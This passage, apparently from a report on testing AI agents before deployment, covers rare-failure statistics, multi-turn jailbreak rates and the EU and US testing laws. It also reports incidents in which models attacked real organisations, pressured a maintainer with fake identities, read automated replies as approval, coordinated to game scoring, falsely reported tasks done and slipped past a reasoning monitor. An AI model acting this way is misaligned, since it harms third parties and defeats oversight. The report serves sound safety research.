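Failures can also cluster on a detail that no tester would think important. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on school mathematics problems, using about 100,000 versions of each that differed only in names and numbers. On one problem, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures came when a particular fraction was 2/7. On another, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's failures came when an area was 35. A test suite that left out 2/7 would make gpt-oss-20b look far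 more reliable on that problem than it is, and adding more versions without that fraction wouldn't help. These were arithmetic mistakes, and safety failures may cluster more or less.

### An attacker can ask again

The calculation so far suits an ordinary user who asks once, not an attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of getting dangerous help, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

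1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that refuses 99.9% of the time still has about a 63% chance of complying at least once in 1,000 independent attempts.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five fairly small open-weight models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, without using jailbreaks. When they took only each model's most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 tries at every request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them and Qwen to 63.9%. Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, went from 0.3% to 17.9%. A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and such judges can label harmless answers as harmful.

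Trying a few different wordings of a request can be much more likely to get a harmful answer than repeating it. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each request, none meant to trick the target model. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering harmfully. For the most effective paraphrase, the estimate was 28%. An attacker who sent the original question 10,000 times would have only about a 0.13% chance of getting even one harmful answer.

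A fixed *p* therefore understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each wording has its own probability, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₖ),

and a single wording with a high probability can outweigh thousands of refusals. A company that reports its agent's average refusal rate on a fixed list of requests leaves out the number that matters most, which is the highest probability an attacker could find.

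Monitoring can limit how many attempts an attacker gets. If the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, the 63% in the earlier example falls to 2%, unless the attacker opens more accounts. This limit doesn't apply to an open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer. The attacker also has to recognise a good answer. Someone breaking into a network finds out quickly whether a piece of code works, but a novice with 1,000 different laboratory protocols may not know which one is right. So repeated attempts probably add more to the risk in cybersecurity than in biology.

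### Reaching further than plain sampling

Testers can measure rare failures with fewer trials if they look where failures are likely and then correct for having done so. Williams and colleagues suggest doing this in later versions of their simulation through stratified sampling. The tester divides conversations into groups, samples the riskier groups more heavily, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of real use:

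overall rate = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + …

Each W is a group's share of conversations and each r is that group's failure rate. Suppose that all the failures in the one-in-10-million example come from the 0.1% of conversations that concern hazardous biology. The failure rate within that group is then 1 in 10,000, so the model has to answer only 30,000 of those conversations, instead of 30 million of all kinds, for a 95% chance of showing the failure. The developer still needs a pool of about 30 million conversations to find those 30,000, but sorting old conversations takes less computation than generating new answers to them. The method fails if the danger lies in a group that nobody thought risky. Williams and colleagues add that the method would also miss dangers from a model's new tools if the old conversations give the model no reason to use them.

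Kim and colleagues automated the search for risky groups. Their software starts with random versions of a problem, records which names and numbers appear in the failures, and samples those more often in the next round. It then gives each failure a lower weight to correct for the extra sampling. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about a tenth of its value takes around 10 million trials with plain sampling. In the best case in the study, the targeted method needed 156 times fewer trials for the same precision. But the software uses only failures to adjust its sampling, so it can't improve its search until it has found one. The researchers left out combinations of model and problem that produced too few failures to analyse, and catastrophic misuse would probably produce too few as well.

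Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared in any test. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic. The method depends on the fact that a query that gets a refusal today may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They proceed as follows:

1. They estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
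2. They convert each one into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
4. They extend the line to estimate the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1 in 10,000. Extending the line gives about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could therefore predict serious problems even if every answer in the test was harmless.

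The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their set-ups for this task, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been off by much more. Most of these tests measured only the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling full answers takes a lot of compute.

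The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. The researchers think the trend line could extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked. The forecasts also assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the testers, with no attacker adapting to the model's refusals. This assumption is the most likely to fail when the risk is misuse.

In work published in 2026, Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed to estimate the elicitation probabilities. They adjust a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. They checked their estimates against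 10,000 ordinary samples, so estimates of much smaller probabilities, such as the 1 in 8 million above, are unconfirmed. The method needs access to the model's weights, so a deployer that rents its model could not use it. The researchers tried it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that a deployer could use with access only to prompts and responses. It breaks a rare event into a chain of more likely ones. The method starts with 1,000 random prompts, keeps the 100 that produce the most extreme responses, generates variations of them that produce responses at least as extreme, and repeats. Each round reaches responses about ten times rarer. The researchers used 3,700 prompts to estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 gives a response of at least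 20,000 tokens. After three rounds of selection, 335 in 1,000 responses were that long, which gave an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000.

Excessive length isn't dangerous to people, and it is unusually easy to work with because every response has a length. But if a model refuses all of the first 1,000 requests for help with a weapon, every response may get the same harm score, and then the software can't pick out a worst tenth to build on. The estimates also changed by up to a factor of 100 when Eshra and colleagues generated the random prompts differently, and they warn against reading the estimates as failure rates in real use.

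### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a test result should change someone's opinion. Imagine 1,000 AI systems, of which 100 could contribute to mass harm. (The 10% is only for illustration.) Suppose the test wrongly flags 5% of the 900 safe systems, so that 855 of them pass. The value of a pass then depends on the catch rate, the share of dangerous systems that the test flags:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(D)(1 − *c*) / [P(D)(1 − *c*) + (1 − P(D))(1 − *f*)]

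P(D) is the probability of danger before the test, *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the false-alarm rate.

| Catch rate | Dangerous systems that pass, out of 100 | Chance that a system that passes is dangerous | Chance that a system that fails is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 10.5% | 0% |
| 50% | 50 | 5.5% | 53% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 68% |

If a test catches no dangerous systems but flags some safe ones, a pass makes danger slightly more likely, because the test has removed only safe systems. A test unrelated to the danger would more plausibly flag 5% of both safe and dangerous systems, so a pass would leave the probability of danger at exactly 10%. The procurement agent's purchasing tests are roughly like this when the danger is advice on building a weapon.

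The number of trials limits the catch rate. Simulating 1 million conversations would catch at most 9.5% of models that fail once in 10 million conversations. With the same prior and false-alarm rate, a pass would lower the probability of danger only from 10% to 9.6%.

A second test helps only if it catches systems that the first one misses. If two tests each catch 50% of dangerous systems and their mistakes are independent, passing both lowers the probability that a system is dangerous from 10% to 3.0%. If both tests leave out the same route to harm and so miss the same systems, passing both lowers it only to about 5.5%, and adding more such tests doesn't lower it further.

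### Why nobody knows the catch rate

To measure a catch rate, testers need systems they already know to be faulty. Tuan and Sanyal's planted business errors made this measurement possible, but there were only 25, so a catch rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

Catastrophic misuse is much harder to measure because there is no collection of models that have contributed to mass-casualty attacks. Under the zero-failure bound, a tester would have to run a test on 59 independently chosen dangerous systems, and catch every one, to be 95% confident that the test catches at least 95% of such systems.

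Testers can create substitutes by training a harmful ability or a hidden fault into a model and asking a separate team to find it. This is worth doing because a test that misses planted dangers is clearly inadequate. A good result is harder to interpret because testers can only plant dangers they have already thought of. Attackers can also study a published test and look for something it doesn't cover, so last year's catch rate may overstate what the test would catch now.

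Experience after release corrects mistakes about common failures, but it would do so very slowly for mass-casualty attacks. In the hypothetical example from the first section, ten people attempt an attack in a decade, each with a 1% chance of success, and a model then doubles both the number of people and their chance of success. The chance of a decade with no successful attack falls from 90% to 67%, so a developer that had wrongly passed the model would probably see no successful attack for ten years.

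## What a test environment leaves out

Running more trials doesn't help if every trial leaves out the conditions that produce the harm. The laboratory company would probably test its procurement agent on one request at a time, in a sandbox with simulated suppliers and no other agents. In use, the agent may hold long conversations, act on real websites and deal with other companies' agents. Someone planning an attack may also ask it for help with only one small part of the plan.

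### Conversations that escalate

Many safety benchmarks send a model one message and grade one reply. Anthropic criticised this design in its recommendations for safety testing, published on 13 November 2026, warning that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*).

In one of Anthropic's examples, described by the Indian newspaper Business Standard, a user presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each of the user's questions could come from a caring family member, but the whole conversation can reveal that the user wants to target vulnerable people.

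The kind of test that Anthropic recommends works roughly as follows:

1. The testers define the behaviour they want to measure, and specialists in the subject decide what a good answer looks like.
2. A second model plays the user and responds to each answer, so the conversation can develop differently every time.
3. A grader reads the whole conversation and fails the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point.
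4. The testers also count how often the model refuses harmless requests.
5. They compare automated grades with those of human experts and report the statistical uncertainty.

The fourth step is there because a model can get a perfect refusal score by refusing everything. Anthropic points out that a model that refuses every question about suicide would score well while failing people who need support. Similarly, if the laboratory company's agent refuses every question about toxins, it can't tell a safety officer how to store them. Anthropic wants models to help with legitimate work in biology and cybersecurity but withhold the operational details that would enable harm, so a grader has to judge what an answer contains. Automated graders sometimes get this wrong, for example by passing an answer that contains harmful information because it also includes a warning.

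Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, has compared attacks made in a single message with attacks spread over a conversation. According to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, Cisco tested 15 commercial models with 30,090 single adversarial messages and with 1,456 conversations containing 6,986 messages. The table gives attack success rates for five of the models. The last column is calculated, and shows how often at least one of five independent attempts would succeed if each had the single-message success rate. It assumes five attempts because the conversations averaged nearly five messages.

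| Model | Single message | Conversation | Five independent attempts (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.3% | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.1% | 88.3% | 88% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% | over 99% |

For Claude and Grok, the extra attempts alone could account for the higher rate in conversations. GPT-5.4 failed about twice as often as the calculation predicts, which suggests that the build-up of the conversation helped the attacker. This comparison is rough because attempts within a conversation are not really independent, and Nova Micro's result suggests that the attacks in single messages and in conversations were not equally effective.

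The ranking of the models, which matters to a buyer, depends on the type of test. GPT-5.4 looks slightly safer than Claude Opus 4.6 on single messages but clearly less safe in conversations. Cisco concludes that the single-message failure rate does not reliably predict what happens when an attacker can adapt. Settings also mattered. Turning on Grok's reasoning cut its failure rate in conversations from 88.3% to 43.5%.

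Five messages is still a short conversation. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) notes that existing multi-turn tests typically stop after three to ten turns. The open-source models in that study gave safe answers 85–100% of the time on the first turn, but those rates did not reliably predict their behavior in much longer conversations.

Longer conversations may also be harder to grade. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026), which reviews tests of how models respond to people in distress, describes a study in which three psychiatrists rated 360 single replies and agreed poorly because their clinical approaches differed. Biosecurity experts might similarly disagree about when a technician's curiosity becomes suspicious.

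Cisco attacked the models directly, without the filters that a company might add, so its rates probably overstate the risk from a well-filtered enterprise agent. The rates also cover material such as hate speech and specialised advice, and don't show help with weapons separately. However, a filter that checks each message separately can miss an attack spread over several messages, just as a single-message test can. The laboratory company could look for this weakness fairly cheaply by having a second model play a technician over 50 turns. It should also test the agent's memory, because an agent that remembers earlier orders is in effect having a conversation that lasts for months.

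### When a test reached real people

An agent in a sandbox can deceive only simulated people. In July 2026, AISI accidentally discovered how some models behave when they can reach real people.

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cyber exercise in which seven models attacked simulated networks to retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block help with attacks, to measure the most the models could do.

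In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it, which the maintainer refused to do.

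The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security team noticed unusual outgoing traffic on 28 July. The team ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI found no evidence that the behaviour caused harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases only an attentive person had prevented it.

Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. AISI thinks they did so because they were persistent and the task was hard. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in runs where agents had the instructions they needed. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet.

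AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real. It had no clear indication of similar activity outside tests, and it notes that the public can't buy the models in the configurations it used.

The 21% is therefore a poor estimate for a filtered enterprise product. The procurement agent's job is to buy supplies, while AISI had instructed its agents to break into networks. But agents can also be hostile towards real people outside cyber tests. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a popular software library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind (Anthropic, 2026). The procurement agent would have no reason to do anything similar in a sandbox where simulated suppliers always accept its orders.

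### What Anthropic's tests had not anticipated

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The review found three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open.

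The three models responded differently to evidence that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that it was in a simulation, and it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. An internal research model eventually realised that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

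Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasonably believed what it told them. It changed its view after restarting the models from points partway through the incidents and altering the evidence they saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change what Mythos 5 did, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring, because it continued the attack in most of the repeated runs. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing.

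The first review had also missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

Anthropic's audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. Anthropic says it had never tried a cyber exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real and no permitted solution. It has since built a simulated one, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would treat a real target.

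Anthropic also checked whether its safeguards would have stopped the original incidents. The results are the most relevant evidence for a company that buys a product with these safeguards. The cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. A separate classifier that checks autonomous actions in products such as Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But a monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

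The developer tested its own safeguards against incidents it already knew about. The tests suggest that a filtered model would be much safer than the models in these incidents, and that a company should be wary of any safeguard that relies on the agent's own account of what it is doing.

### Realism reveals harmful actions and lets them do harm

AISI later looked for the same kind of behaviour in a simulation, where no real maintainer could receive a message, and again switched off the cyber classifiers. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people rely on. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack of this kind in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

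AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets elsewhere. It often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A company's agent could also treat an automatic reply as approval. If the procurement agent asks the safety officer to approve an order and receives an out-of-office message, the purchasing system should block the order until a person responds.

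OpenAI's own test put the two models in the opposite order. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for Astra. Both results could be correct, because the two organisations used different scenarios. But a company that saw only OpenAI's figures would think Astra had stopped exceeding its limits. A few days after publishing its system card for Astra, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

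A simulation protects outsiders, but the model may notice that it is in one, which AISI considers the main limitation of its Astra results. Live access removes the clues an imitation internet gives, but it exposes people who never agreed to take part in the test. AISI learned more from its July exercise than it would have from a sealed version, but real maintainers had to deal with an agent that was trying to deceive them.

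A model that recognises a simulation won't necessarily behave better in it. In *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI reports that models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were useful for comparing models even though the rates they measured didn't match those in real use.

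One compromise is to allow limited live access and stop the agent before it does damage. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its cyber ranges, along with monitoring that can block actions during a run. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic describes a classifier that detects when a model is aggressively probing its test environment or has unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

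This reveals the attempt at much lower risk, but testers lose the rest of the run. They can't see whether the agent would have stopped or created another fake identity when a maintainer objected. The monitor also has to recognise a harmful action in time. Ryan reports that Anthropic temporarily stopped many of its tests with internet access, which made its testing somewhat less realistic.

Better simulations help, but even elaborate ones leave things out. AISI's newer range, a well-protected imitation company called Zero Energy, had no security team, real users or cloud identity services, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The lack of a security team makes an attack easier, but the lack of users can make it harder, because the attacker has no one to deceive. The net effect of such omissions is hard to predict.

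Realistic tests are hardest to run safely where a mistake could kill people. A water utility can't use its working treatment plant to test how an agent behaves in difficult conditions. It can test the agent on a copy of the control system that reproduces the real alarms and delays as closely as possible, but the copy won't include a tired night-shift operator who approves a change without reading it. The utility could run a drill with its own staff to test some of these human responses, as long as the agent's actions can't affect the real plant.

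### Agents that meet other agents

An agent that behaves well alone may behave differently among other agents, or among people who are not its owners. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) studied agents in a live laboratory environment, where they had lasting memory, email accounts, access to files and the chat service Discord, and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers interacted with them for two weeks, sometimes as ordinary users and sometimes as attackers.

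The study describes 11 cases in detail. Agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. Some used resources without limit, and others passed unsafe practices on to each other. In several cases, an agent reported finishing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

These failures would be hard to find with a list of prompts. A test needs at least two people with different rights to show an agent obeying the wrong person. Showing a bad habit spread requires at least two agents and enough time for one to influence the other. However, the study was exploratory and deliberately collected failures, so its 11 cases don't show how often such failures would happen in a company. The disclosed emails and damaged files are also far less serious than mass harm. A company that restricts who can instruct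 its agent and what commands it can run would prevent many such failures.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved far more agents. METR reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scoring worked.

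A test of one agent at a time could not have shown that hundreds would cooperate. Communication also changes the arithmetic of rare failures. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of thinking of a particular forbidden shortcut (an invented figure). If the agents are isolated, 1.2 of them will think of it on average. If they can exchange messages, there is a 70% chance that at least one will think of it and could pass it on to all the others:

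1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,200 ≈ 0.70.

If every agent copied the shortcut as soon as one found it, the average number using it would rise from 1.2 to about 840. Real agents won't all copy each other, and about 500 of the agents in the Hugging Face incident did not join the attack. But a failure that looks negligible in tests of single agents could still become common in a large group.

Agents also coordinated, on a smaller scale, in AISI's July incident. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, although AISI had set them up as separate trials. In Anthropic's four incidents, by contrast, each model worked alone and did not try to coordinate with others.

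OpenAI now tests whether agents carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. Such tests are useful to the laboratory company, whose procurement agent may soon receive messages from suppliers' sales agents. In a test, the company could imitate a sales agent that claims the safety officer has approved an order, but it can't test the real sales agents, which belong to other companies and may change without notice.

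The Hugging Face incident is more relevant to a company that runs hundreds of agents with shared files than to one that runs a single filtered purchasing agent. A company with hundreds of agents should test them together and monitor the channels between them. But agents that cooperate to beat a scoring system wouldn't necessarily help a person who wants to kill someone.

### A harmful plan in harmless pieces

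A person can also spread a harmful plan over many requests so that no single request looks alarming. Anthropic described such a case in its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). It attributed the campaign to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them.

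The operators had divided the attack into small technical tasks and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company testing defences. Security companies do ask for such tasks, so Claude could complete many of them without seeing their overall purpose. Anthropic detected the campaign through its monitoring and banned the accounts it identified.

This case is more relevant to enterprise products than the accidents in cyber tests, because the group used a commercial product rather than a version with its safeguards switched off. It shows that ordinary safeguards can fail when someone hides the purpose of the work. But the attack was espionage directed by skilled operators, and it hurt no one physically.

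The same problem occurs in biology. WHDH's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* covers a later report, from September 2026, on misuse that Anthropic had found since the previous December. In one case, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for research that could have made the chikungunya virus more dangerous, though such research can also contribute to vaccines. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic became more concerned when it found signs that the work was for a military research body, and it blocked the activity even though it could not always tell what such research was for. A test made up of written requests would usually leave out this kind of evidence about who is asking and why.

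Some arithmetic shows why seeing several requests together helps. Let the prior odds be the number of attackers for each honest user, and let each L be how many times more common a particular request is among attackers than among honest users. If the requests are independent within each group, the odds that someone who makes all five is an attacker are

posterior odds = prior odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃ × L₄ × L₅.

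Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is one attacker for every 100,000 honest users, and that attackers are five times as likely as honest users to make each of five requests. Someone who makes one of the requests has about a 1-in-20,000 chance of being an attacker, and no sensible company would investigate on that basis. Someone who makes all five has odds of 3,125 to 100,000, or about a 3% chance, which is high enough to justify having a person look at the account.

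Now suppose the attacker makes each request through a different company's agent. Each of the five companies sees a 1-in-20,000 chance and does nothing. Each may have tested its agent thoroughly and found that it handles such requests correctly. No company could have found the danger with more testing of its own agent, because no agent did anything wrong.

The developer of the underlying model may be able to see more. If it can link the accounts behind all five requests, its monitoring can connect the requests, as Anthropic did when it banned linked accounts. It can also compare them with the patterns of earlier attackers, which the companies have never seen. This evidence is available only after deployment, because before then there is no history of user requests to examine.

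Account monitoring has its own weaknesses. In the example, 97 of every 100 people it flags would be innocent. The share who are not innocent is probably even lower than 3%, because an honest virologist who asks one of the five questions is more likely to ask the others. If the laboratory company sends all its employees' requests through one account, the developer may also fail to notice that one technician keeps returning to the same subject. The company can see the technician's requests at work, but not those made from a private account at home.

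The laboratory company can partly make up for this by keeping records for each employee and reviewing related requests and orders together. It can test that system before deployment by placing harmless orders that are suspicious only in combination and checking whether anyone notices. But if the technician divides the plan among models from different developers, or does the sensitive part with an open-weight model on a private computer, neither the company nor any one developer will have a record of the whole plan.

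## Who is able and obliged to test for what

Four kinds of organisation can test an agent before deployment: the model's developer, a government institute such as AISI, an independent evaluator such as METR, and the company that deploys the agent. Each lacks something that another has. Only the deployer can run some of the tests, but laws on catastrophic AI risk put testing duties on developers, so the deployer mostly decides for itself whether to run them.

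### What each tester has

| | Developer | Government institute | Independent evaluator | Deploying company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Complete, including the weights and versions without safeguards | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the developer agrees to share, often only for days | The finished product with its safeguards on |
| Expertise in weapons or intrusion | Specialist teams at the largest developers | Specialists, with the easiest route to advice from security agencies | Often deep, but in one field | Usually none in weapons |
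| Secret information and hazardous material | Mostly harmless stand-ins | Best placed to use classified information | Depends on its partners | Permits for its own research only |
| Knowledge of the agent's real tools, users and permissions | Very little | Very little | Very little, unless the company hires it | Complete |

AISI and METR have both tested models with fewer safeguards than the public version, but only with the developer's cooperation. Testers can use stand-ins for hazardous material, which reduces the need for permission to handle it. The 2025 laboratory trial, for example, used a safe virus. The laboratory company might be the only one of the four with its own licensed laboratory, but its permits would cover its own research and wouldn't let it check whether a model's advice about a pathogen works.

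The deploying company is the worst placed to measure what a model can do. It mostly sees refusals, and it has nobody who could judge a weapons plan if the model produced one. A serious attempt to extract such a plan might also get the company's account closed, and a successful one would leave dangerous instructions on its employees' computers.

The company is much better placed to test affordances, partly because the number of cases can be small. Suppose its purchasing rules distinguish five job roles, 20 categories of controlled item, three states of approval and two kinds of delivery address. That makes

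5 × 20 × 3 × 2 = 600 kinds of order.

Software can send all 600 orders to the purchasing system without involving the model and record which ones go through. If the system blocks every order that lacks the right signature, it will do so even when someone has jailbroken the agent. The company can test every kind of order its rules recognise, whereas no tester could try every possible conversation with a model. The test would still miss a dangerous item that a supplier had put in the wrong category, and it does not check the agent's advice.

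### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most direct duty to test. This duty applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these developers must evaluate their models with standardised protocols, carry out and document adversarial testing, and reduce the risks they find. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to enforce these duties with fines. For models already on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

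Developers can demonstrate compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing it is voluntary, but its requirements are much more specific than the Act's:

- Before release, signatories evaluate the model's capabilities, propensities, affordances or effects for each systemic risk. They include open-ended tests that might reveal behaviour nobody expected.
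- They add a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements and safeguards that people get around.
- They release the model only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.
- They tell the EU's AI Office how they ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's abilities. They also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

Five samples can show the AI Office what a test looked like, but not how often the model fails.

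According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the Code's appendix, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A signatory may skip this step only if it can't find a suitable evaluator after reasonable efforts, or if a similar model has already been shown to be safe enough.

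The second exception depends partly on benchmarks. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article on the Code, lists comparable benchmark performance as one of the criteria for "similarly safe". Whether a model meets that criterion can depend on which benchmark is used. Model C, the hypothetical virology model, would pass as similar on a general test but not on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

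The Code covers models rather than the systems that companies build with them, but signatories should consider software they can reasonably foresee others adding. A developer could be expected to foresee purchasing agents in general, but not this company's $2,000 limit.

### What three US states require

California, New York and Illinois define a frontier model almost identically, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's. They place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

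California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk and what they do about the results. When they release a model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved. They can include all this in a system card. They may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

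The law doesn't require a particular test, token budget or threshold, so a developer with a weak method could probably comply by describing it honestly and using it.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same plan but requires the framework to describe the developer's methods "in detail". It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a notice from the law firm Wiley.

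The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds a yearly independent audit from 2028, which neither of the other two states requires, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The auditor examines the developer's internal controls and checks whether the developer has complied with the law, which is different from testing the model. An auditor could therefore correctly report full compliance by a developer whose tests had missed a dangerous ability.

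| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ |
| Testing | The Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing | Large developers publish and follow their own framework | As in California, described in detail | As in California, from 2028 |
| Outside check | Signatories of the Code use outside evaluators, with exceptions | Developers disclose any evaluators' involvement | As in California | Disclosure, plus a yearly compliance audit from 2028 |
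| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Duty on an ordinary deployer to test for catastrophic misuse | None in the rules for these models | None | None | None |

All three state laws also require a developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### What deployers owe and what they get

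The laboratory company has no duties under the three state laws, because it didn't train the model. It can report a critical safety incident through the channels the states set up for the public. It could still face a lawsuit under ordinary law. New York's act expressly leaves a large developer free to argue that another person or organisation was responsible for a harm, and the deployer would be an obvious candidate.

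In Europe, a company that builds on a general-purpose model has a right to some information about it. The European Commission lists the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, instructions for connecting it to other software, and facts about its data. The list does not include results of dangerous-capability tests. The detailed report that the Code describes goes to the AI Office, so the company may have to ask the developer for the findings that matter most to it.

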